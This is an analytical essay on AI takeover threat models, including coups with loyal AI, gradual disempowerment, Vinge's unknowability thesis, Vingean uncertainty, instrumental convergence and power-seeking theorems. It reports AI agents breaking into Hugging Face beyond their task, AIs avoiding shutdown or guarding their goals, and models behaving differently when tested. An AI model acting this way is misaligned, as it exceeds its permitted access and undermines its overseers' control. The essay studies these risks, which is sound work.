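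A dictatorship established by this kind of coup could last longer than earlier ones. Dictators have usually had to fear their own officers, but AI officers might never plot and could transfer their obedience to a chosen heir. If the AIs had hidden aims, however, the dictator would be in a weak position because he would have dismissed every human who might have stopped the AIs.

### What people would lose

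In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach has power over the players, but doesn't dominate them if they agree to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

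People can suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines AIs building a civilisation across the galaxy while humans keep the Earth, comfortable and free but with no say in most of what happens. By his definition, a coup that installed a human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. The dictator would still dominate nearly everyone alive, leaving them no influence over the future.

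Bales asks when AIs that acquire power would disempower people in these ways. They might not, because one agent's ability to achieve things need not reduce another's. A scientist who cures cancer, for example, becomes wealthy while restoring patients' health. AIs would need a reason to dominate people. Bales suggests that they might have one only in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to overpower humans but still have something to gain from human labour or something to fear from human resistance. Even then, they might do better by trading with people than by using force.

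AIs could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources people need. Bales thinks this is most likely if some AIs have goals so broad that no amount of resources would satisfy them. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on extremely powerful AIs, and that the case for expecting such AIs is speculative.

That conclusion applies to AIs that seize power. Bales sets aside human power grabs and the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. In his notes, he allows that many AIs with modest goals might together disenfranchise people or use up resources that people need. This is close to gradual disempowerment and doesn't require any AI to have boundless ambitions.

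Bales argues that AIs that don't need people have less reason to dominate them, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their influence because nobody needs them. Both can be right, since AIs that don't try to dominate people might still outbid them for land and electricity.

### How capable the AI would have to be

An AI can replace people without being cleverer than they are. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries were no more intelligent than horses, but they did the work more cheaply. In the same way, an employer may choose an AI that is slightly worse than a human worker because it costs a hundredth as much.

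Economists have a standard reason to doubt that human labour would become worthless. Even if AIs were better at every job, people could still do the jobs in which their disadvantage was smallest, as long as there weren't enough AIs to do everything. That would keep people in work, though not necessarily at a wage they could live on. The slow route therefore requires AI to be abundant as well as capable. It also requires abundant robots, because institutions need nurses, electricians and police officers as much as they need people at computers.

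Gradual disempowerment therefore assumes more capable AI than its name suggests. Chin lists the AI competence it requires as "variable", which is fair for the early stages, when a company replaces its call centre or a ministry lets software draft its regulations. But institutions can stop needing people altogether only if AI matches or beats people at most paid work, at a lower price. No single program has to be superhuman for that, but together the programs would run an economy better than humanity could, and Bostrom might well have called them a collective superintelligence. Christiano's story assumes even more capable AI, because in it human reasoning can't keep up with manipulation by machines.

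Neither route requires an AI that invents a strategy no human could imagine. A coup with openly loyal machines comes closest to needing only human-level AI, because the plotters supply the plan and the motive, and the machines only have to obey. The machines could also keep the plotters in power afterwards, since governments have held down large populations for decades with police of ordinary intelligence. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone trying to stop people from regaining control, so it is more likely to stay reversible unless the AIs become much more capable or somebody uses them to hold on to power.

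## Vinge's opaque wall and whether some minds are beyond understanding

People can describe a coup by obedient robots, or a state that no longer needs its taxpayers, because they already know what soldiers and tax officials do. Vernor Vinge got stuck when he tried to describe an ability that nobody has. His short story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer. The natural sequel would have been about the first human with such a link. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

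Campbell was exaggerating. In 1959 Daniel Keyes had published "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation turns a man with an intellectual disability into a scientific genius. But Keyes's hero is brilliant in the way real scientists are, and Keyes could describe the character's discoveries without making any himself. A character far cleverer than any real person would need plans and remarks that the author couldn't think of.

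By 1993 Vinge believed that all "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to work out what technology will really do, had run into the same trouble, an "opaque wall across the future". Writers had once been able to put superhuman minds millions of years in the future, along with galactic empires. Now even a story about settling the nearby planets seemed to lie beyond the wall, because Vinge expected superhuman minds by 2030 at the latest. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that his colleagues had developed a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or keeping them out of the plot. His own trick, in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, was to invent a galaxy where high intelligence can exist only in certain regions.

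Vinge's wall therefore described what novelists found hard to write. A novelist needs conversations, inventions and a plot, but someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence needs to know much less, such as whether anyone is likely to survive. The novelists' difficulty is only weak evidence that nobody can answer that question.

### Unknowable, or only harder to understand

Vinge attributed the wall to strong superhumanity, meaning minds that differ from ours in kind rather than just in speed. A faster human mind would still do human work, and people could understand any part of it if they studied for long enough. He expected strongly superhuman minds to be stranger, able to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, merge parts of themselves with parts of others, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He doubted that such a world would fit the usual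 ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

Vinge liked to explain the difference with a time machine. In a passage that the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he imagines bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997. Someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would stay "permanently clueless". In *Superhuman Imagination*, a later interview with Reason, Vinge said that events after the arrival of superhuman minds were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

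In Vinge's comparisons, a smarter mind could explain itself to us if we resemble Twain, but not if we resemble the goldfish. The comparisons illustrate both cases vividly but don't show which one we are in.

Vinge's language mixes a strong claim, that the world beyond the wall is unknowable, with a milder one, that progress there would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress has been. The milder claim allows for partial knowledge, and Vinge's essay contains a good deal of it. He discussed the extinction of humanity and the jobs that superhuman minds might find for human-equivalent ones. He also wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, though he warned that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might not be obvious. None of this would make sense if the world beyond the wall were literally unknowable.

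Running thousands of copies of the same mind, one of the strange features on his list, has become ordinary practice at AI companies. A kind of mind can be very unlike a human one and still be open to study. When a group of near-copies attacked Hugging Face, METR could still work out which of them did what, and usually why.

### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* because he thought conversations about the idea usually changed subject before anyone had tested it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

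As a doctoral student, Nick Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" to mean three different things: "verticality", a point at which technology advances extremely fast; "superintelligence", the creation of superhuman AI; and "unpredictability", a point beyond which nobody can predict anything except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He accepted that the first two might happen together but doubted that the third would come with them. A 2013 chapter by the novelist David Brin and others reprints his comment.

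He called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people can't know the future, not just that they know little about it. If that were right, nobody would have any reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

This is a reason to hope that the claim is false, but it isn't evidence against it. It does show how much the claim would have to rule out, because preparation requires only a slight connection between what people do now and what happens later. Parents can't foresee what their child will think at forty, but they know that neglecting the child will probably make things worse. The wall would make preparation pointless only if it hid even connections as loose as that.

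Bostrom expected that, if there were several competing agents, we could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behaviour. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have never seen such a sphere, so either superintelligences are very rare in the part of the universe we can see, or some of them don't behave as Bostrom expected.

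### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that we could predict the future from a superintelligence's values. A superintelligence with advanced technology would be very good at making the world match its desires, so anyone who knew those desires would know roughly what the world would become, without understanding the engineering. If only a few sets of values were likely to prevail, the future would contain only a few "tracks", each leading to the state that one set of values ranks highest. He called this the track hypothesis.

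Bostrom (1997) gave an earlier version of this idea in *Attractors and Values*. He imagined that every civilisation like ours eventually produces one of two religions, A or B. Each is so zealous and adaptable that it takes over the planet, using drugs and electrodes to keep its converts. It then turns the cosmos into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. An observer who knew that religion A had won could predict the distant future of that part of the universe even if they couldn't build a centrifuge. Bostrom's more serious candidates for where civilisations might end up included maximising pleasure, reproduction, or whatever people on average would want to want. He also included annihilation, which hardly anyone values but which might happen anyway.

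He recognised that a superintelligence's world might, in one sense, be as far beyond us as ours is beyond a goldfish. Even if we knew that it wanted to maximise pleasure, we might not be able to calculate what arrangement of matter would do it, and we couldn't imagine how the result would feel from inside.

The greater difficulty is finding out what a superintelligence values. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that it would share its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. That now looks too optimistic, because nobody would have to choose its purpose. Companies train AI systems on large numbers of examples and tests, and discover only afterwards what the systems try to do. OpenAI, for instance, hadn't wanted its agents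 to attack Hugging Face. If training can produce goals that nobody picked, a list of the values influential people hold may not include the superintelligence's.

The track hypothesis is also much more informative about where an AI ends up than about how it behaves in the years before. A pleasure-maximiser and a park-bench-maximiser might behave in much the same way while they are still weak, which is when people could do something about them.

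### Hanson's fog

Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumes minds lie on a single scale, with each one baffled by anything far above it. In his view, the important division is between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, from much more restricted ones. A goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it can't understand anything abstract. Humans can, so someone could explain a smarter mind's ideas to them, though perhaps slowly.

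Hanson pointed out, for example, how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He also did not think complexity would stop humanity as a whole from understanding, since groups already understand and manage things that no individual could. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

Hanson argued that people could understand the general nature of a smarter mind. This is a good answer to Vinge's goldfish comparison, but such understanding offers less protection than it seems to. A club chess player can understand in general terms how a champion plays and still lose every game. The Twain example also assumes a patient and honest guide to explain 1997 to him, and a hostile superintelligence would have no reason to provide one.

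How much a group helps depends on what it is trying to understand. Damien Sullivan, another participant, remarked that supposedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Boeing's engineers understand it together because they divided it into wings, engines and landing gear, which different teams could master. A mind that nobody designed in separate parts might not divide so easily, and adding more people would then help much less.

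### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a software developer, accepted for the sake of argument that people might be like insects to a superhuman mind, and asked how badly insects do at dealing with people. Insects don't understand people, but they probably don't understand anything. Their instincts still amount to a model of the world, so the fair test is whether that model predicts people as well as it predicts everything else. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived alongside people very successfully. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to following their thoughts.

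His examples are mostly insects that people have failed to get rid of, but by the early 1980s the United States had got rid of the screwworm fly, whose maggots eat living cattle. From the 1950s, American scientists bred the flies in enormous numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them. Wild females usually mate only once, so a female that mated with a sterile male left no offspring. The flies' instincts for choosing a mate were working as well as ever. An insect's model covers dangers that its ancestors survived, and a cleverer opponent can exploit the parts that are normally reliable.

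In a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found another reason to worry in the comparison with ants. People usually kill ants when they can, he wrote, because ants cannot receive a request. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, "we'd love ants", and their future would be secure. Software is often much less intelligent than ants, but people keep it because it is easy to put to use. Human language is general enough for a superhuman mind to tell us what it wants. Hanson therefore thought that if such minds found people useless, it would probably be because something else could do the work more cheaply. That is close to the worry behind gradual disempowerment, and better understanding would not remove it.

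Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), later one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, was 18 when he replied to Finney's message *Are posthumans understandable?* He reduced the matter to three questions. Would a superintelligence still need to use matter and energy efficiently? Would it consider humans valuable? If so, would it upgrade them by force? If it needed our atoms and saw no value in us, he wrote, "we're dead". But he said there were excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month.

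Yudkowsky's questions and their possible answers are simple enough for anyone to understand, but it is hard to find out which answers are true. Finney may be right that the predictions people need are simple, but such predictions can still be very hard to make.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge noticed that the criticism had changed since earlier conversations, when people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The participants in 1998 were more likely to accept that this was possible and to object to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

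Vinge defended the mild claim that progress and technology in a superhuman world would, at the very least, be qualitatively different from those of the past and less knowable. He thought this form of the claim "still very credible". He was much more cautious in disputing Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this," he admitted. He gave some reasons for his intuition against it, but apologised that several depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

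He kept the intuition and said it still made him support the strong claim. But he added that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast amount of its processing would happen below awareness, as much of ours already does.

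Such a mind might be easy to talk to and still hard to understand. If someone asked why it had chosen a plan, it might say only that the plan looked right, as an experienced doctor sometimes says only that a case looked wrong. That answer could be honest but of little use to anyone who wanted to check the reasoning.

Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Anders Sandberg, another participant, had compared the habit to ending an inquiry by calling something the will of God. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if they arrived gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death." It could hardly be that important if nobody could know anything about those minds, so he seems to have relied on the mild claim in practice.

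Hanson took much the same view in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). He wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

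Hanson read Vinge's argument as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated for most of the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without changing the rate of progress much. These are fair objections to an argument from speed, but they have less force against strong superhumanity, because those computers became faster without becoming a better kind of mind.

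Later that month Vinge explained in another message why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", which some of the others favoured. He thought "horizon" suggested a change like past technological ones, which people had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected this one to be more like the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish". But he allowed that people who enhanced their own minds might adapt to it easily. So whether the change looks like a wall or a horizon might depend on how much help a person has in thinking.

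### Whether understanding could fail in principle

Vinge never developed his intuition into a theory. The philosopher Colin McGinn had come close to one in 1989 with the idea of "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why there couldn't be minds that grasp things we can't.

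He also thought he had found an example, the theory that would explain how brains produce consciousness. People learn about their experiences only by looking inward, and about their neurons only by examining brains. McGinn argued that neither method, nor any reasoning based on them, would ever give people the concept that connects the two. He didn't think the connection was supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

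The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons, because they can't even understand the question. People, however, can ask how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn could still be right, because people may be able to ask a question without being able to understand the answer. But even then, the limit he describes isn't much like Vinge's wall, since people who can't explain pain can still predict that someone who touches a hot stove will feel it.

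The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind can. He starts from the premise that a sufficiently general computer can perform any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. He infers that an alien or an AI could understand something we couldn't only because it had more speed or memory, and that people can use machines to make up the difference. To him, claiming that some things would be beyond us even with those machines is equivalent to appealing to the supernatural.

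David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is less sure that people could tell if Deutsch were wrong. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he points out that a paramecium, a single-celled creature, can't conceive of a question, let alone the questions it is failing to ask. Human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, and so far it seems able to describe physical reality. Wolpert asks whether that is a lucky coincidence or whether people can't conceive of the parts of reality that their symbols leave out.

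### Eighty lifetimes for part of a word

Deutsch's argument depends on the phrase "given enough time and memory". In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple kind of computing machine and showed that a single machine of this kind can carry out any computation that the others can, given unlimited time and storage. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same rules, so in that sense nothing a computer does is beyond human reach.

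Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses all of them to produce each token. That takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or $2 \times 10^{11}$ in total. Someone who did one operation per second and never slept would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 6{,}300 \text{ years}$$

to produce a single token, which is often only part of a word. That is about eighty lifetimes. All eight billion people on Earth, working together without mistakes or delays, could do it in 25 seconds.

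Someone with unlimited time could carry out every step of a model's computation and still not know why the model produced a particular token. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Philosophers still argue about whether the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but the man clearly doesn't. Someone can therefore carry out every step of a computation without understanding what it is about.

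Deutsch replies with the good point that explaining something doesn't mean repeating every step. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and saves people from memorising the past positions of the planets. If a superintelligence's reasons had a summary that short, a student might learn in a term what took the machine the equivalent of a million years to discover. Schoolchildren already learn ideas that the best mathematicians of antiquity lacked.

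Some things have no short summary. Mathematicians can prove that most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than the string itself. Similarly, a superhuman plan might depend on millions of small facts that the machine had weighed together, none of them decisive. People could understand any one of these facts, and perhaps check that the plan worked, as they can already check some proofs they can't follow. But they might never be able to hold the whole reason in their minds, even if they could form every concept involved, because the shortest accurate explanation could take longer than a human life to read.

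The same distinction narrows Wolpert's worry. An AI that runs on ordinary computer chips is a finite program with a finite list of numbers, so a complete description of its mechanism already exists in human symbols, even if those symbols leave out much of reality. McGinn's possibility is harder to exclude, because someone could have the complete description and still lack the concept needed to understand it. People have often acquired new concepts, such as natural selection, but nobody knows whether they could acquire every concept a much smarter mind might use.

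So Deutsch may be right that people could eventually understand a superintelligence, but Vinge may still be right that they won't understand it soon enough. Another message from the same mailing-list debate, headed *Re: The Singularity*, accepted that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, but conceded that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time they reached it. The writer compared this to an 8086, an Intel processor from 1978, trying to break codes that a far more advanced chip made and changed every day. A regulator who needs ten years to understand an AI system is in a similar position if the company replaces the system every year.

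## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve but not what it will do

Someone who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning may still be able to predict how its plans will turn out. A bookmaker taking bets on a chess champion, for example, may be a poor chess player, because the job only requires judging who will probably win.

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work about making advanced AI safe, names the bookmaker's position after Vinge. The term means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. As the agent gets better, people can be less confident about its next action and more confident about the result.

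In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. They did know that it would try to win, because they had written it to search for winning positions.

### Yampolskiy's proof

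Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented this argument as a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019):

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

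The proof has to assume that the person can predict every decision, because some decisions are easy to predict. When a world champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Most club players can predict that a champion will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy allows for this. He claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance. The proof therefore doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable. People may care most about a few decisions, such as whether an AI would resist being switched off, and those might be easy to predict.

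The third step also ignores time. A strong amateur with a week to think might find a move that a champion found in three minutes, but would lose to the champion in any timed game. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that people could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by hand, though, as with a language model's arithmetic, this would take far longer than a lifetime. Such predictions are possible in principle but would come too late to be useful to anyone who has to act on them.

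A person with a computer can predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, even without knowing the rules of chess. The copy will make the same moves if it receives the same inputs and any random choices come out the same way. Arbital therefore limits the principle to people without "machine aid". It also excludes domains simple enough for perfect play, such as noughts and crosses.

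AI companies have copies of their own models, so they can make this kind of prediction. It is harder when the AI acts in the world, because its inputs depend on what people do next. The copy might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. If the AI is dangerous, running a copy to find out what it would do is dangerous too.

What remains of the proof still rules out any safety plan that requires people to foresee, unaided and in real time, every action of a mind that makes better choices than they do. But an agent's unpredictability is dangerous only if some of the actions it might choose are dangerous. Passengers can't predict every adjustment a pilot will make, and that isn't what makes flying risky. So the proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

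Yampolskiy's better reason for concern is that there are many ways to reach any goal and most have bad side effects. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours to test treatments on them. Someone who had predicted only that it would find a cure might have been right, but would not have foreseen the harm it would do along the way.

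### Deep Blue and the random player

Yudkowsky has a thought experiment that shows how you can predict a result without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. If you give Deep Blue a 30% chance of moving its knight in some position, RandomBlue will move its knight in that position 30% of the time.

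In any position, your forecasts for the two players are identical, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a good chance of beating RandomBlue. If you assign a total probability of 5% to serious blunders at each turn, RandomBlue will make at least one in 87% of 40-move games.

A perfect reasoner couldn't hold both of these expectations. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each one taking account of the moves before it. If $m_k$ is the $k$-th move and $h_k$ is the game so far, then

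$$P(\text{game}) = P(m_1 \mid h_1) \times P(m_2 \mid h_2) \times \dots \times P(m_n \mid h_n)$$

Both players' moves have the same probabilities, so any given game is as likely against one player as against the other. The chance of losing is therefore the same.

Someone with unlimited computing power would notice the mismatch and correct it. They would work out which moves lead to wins and raise the probability that Deep Blue chooses them, until their forecasts for the moves and the result agreed. RandomBlue, using the corrected forecasts, would then win as often as Deep Blue. Real people can't do this because they lack the skill to work out which moves win. They are left with two inconsistent beliefs, and the one about the result is better because it rests on Deep Blue's record.

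People lack what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate this with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person might know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will come out.

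Outside chess, the same gap can arise because the other agent knows facts that the observer doesn't. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving. If the driver instead chose turns at random, with the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to them, Yudkowsky would almost certainly miss his flight. Even a perfect reasoner who didn't know the city could expect the friend to reach the airport and the random driver to fail, because the friend's turns fit the city's layout and the random ones don't. An AI could both reason better than people and know more.

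A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which player makes it. Suppose Deep Blue leaves its queen where you can take it, a move you had given a one in a thousand chance. Deep Blue chose that move after comparing it with the others, so the move probably has an advantage you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just a mistake, and you should take the queen.

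People can't always tell which kind of player they are facing. Late in the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. According to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov took it as a sign of very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had made the program choose a move at random. Someone overseeing a capable AI could easily make Kasparov's mistake, or the opposite one of dismissing a brilliant action as a fault.

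### A forecast in numbers

Suppose you know the rules of chess but have no skill. White has exactly 20 legal first moves, so you give each one a probability of 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, because things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, but it gives you no reason to expect one move over another. If a player had 20 choices on each of 40 turns, your chance of guessing all 40 moves would be about one in $10^{52}$. Even someone who guessed each move correctly half the time would predict all 40 only about once in a trillion attempts.

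Forecasting the result is much easier. Chess organisations use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
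| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player could average 0.91 points per game by winning 82 games out of 100 and drawing the other 18, so an expected score of 0.91 isn't quite a 91% chance of winning. But you can calculate the expected score from the two players' ratings without understanding a single move, and a gap of 800 points leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning.

*Belief in Intelligence* uses a similar comparison to explain what it means to believe that one player is better than another. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess that either player will make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win. The belief still has content, because a series of losses by Kasparov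 would count against it.

Elo ratings are reliable because they come from many games played under the same rules. Nobody has a comparable record of conflicts between governments and superintelligent AIs, so guessing an AI's "rating" at world domination and putting it into the formula would be a mistake. The calculation shows that we can be confident about a result without knowing the moves, but not how confident we should be about such a conflict.

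### What the method needs

Yudkowsky had to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, knew the city and could plan a route in order to predict that he would reach the airport. There also had to be a route that would get them there in time. In general, this kind of prediction requires knowing the agent's goal, and the agent must have a real advantage in the relevant domain and enough freedom to use it.

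If the friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport secretly wanted him to miss his plane, the friend's skill at driving would make Yudkowsky less likely to catch it. If the only bridge to the airport was closed, no amount of skill would help. A chess champion who starts a game without a queen may lose to a much weaker player, and superior intelligence doesn't help anyone win a fair coin toss.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected to the airport example. Nobody can predict how a pinball will bounce, the reader said, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader explained that you can predict where the pinball ends up using only your probabilities for each bounce, so a ball that bounced at random according to those probabilities would also reach the hole. But a chess player who chose moves at random according to your forecasts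 of Kasparov's moves would lose games that Kasparov would win.

A third reader offered a better comparison. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat adjusts its actions to whatever happens, so the result is much steadier than the actions. In a tent in January, the heating might run all night and still fail to reach 20°C. You could easily predict the action, but the usual prediction about the result would be wrong.

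The thermostat also shows that Vingean uncertainty is not mysterious. People reason this way whenever they hire a lawyer or get into a taxi. For an advanced AI, the hardest condition to meet is probably that its goal is known, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. Bostrom's track hypothesis also depends on this condition.

### When nobody knows the goal

We may be able to predict something about an agent without knowing what it wants. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with no obvious purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, because electricity is useful for many purposes.

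Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's best-known example, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An AI might also protect its goals from change, because an AI whose goal is more paperclips will probably get fewer if someone replaces that goal.

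If this is right, people can predict at least one thing about a superintelligence whose goals they don't know. Soares and Fallenstein reason that because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, a superintelligence would by default have a reason to take the resources that people are using, even if it didn't want power for its own sake.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this argument is too quick to assume that an agent would do whatever is useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and many wouldn't want to. The argument for catastrophe requires AIs to pursue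 power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that most would.

The usual reply is that Thorstad has scruples and an AI might not. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an AI that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such mistakes are typical of very simple systems, and that language models understand morality too well to make them on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving people tumours.

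That is encouraging, but an AI's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how it will act. Many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task. They were mostly after information, a standard example of a convergent means. So capable language models do sometimes pursue such means at other people's expense. The break-in is much weaker evidence that they would go as far as disempowering humanity, the claim Thorstad disputes.

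### Power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They consider an agent that moves among a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent cares less about later rewards, and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. They define the agent's power in state $s$ as

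$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a possible set of rewards, $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible rewards. Power is therefore how well the agent could do on average from $s$ onwards when nobody knows which states it will value. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

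Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options usually gives an agent more power. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it can stay forever. If each of the four possible endings has a different random value, the best one will be in the room three times out of four. If the room has 99 places, shutting down is best only once in a hundred. Shutting down usually leaves an agent with a single option, so avoiding it is better for most possible goals.

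Thorstad raises three objections to using this result as evidence of danger. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save whales would also find it useful to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would go on to take resources from others, but they don't prove it.

Another objection is that designers could remove the threat by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in. In the simplified example, if Dreamland had nine places and the room still had three, the agent would prefer Dreamland three times out of four. This is a good objection to the theorem because it shows how much the result depends on how one counts states. It is less convincing as a safety measure, because an AI that wanted to fetch coffee would have no use for the states in Dreamland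 unless training had somehow taught it to value them.

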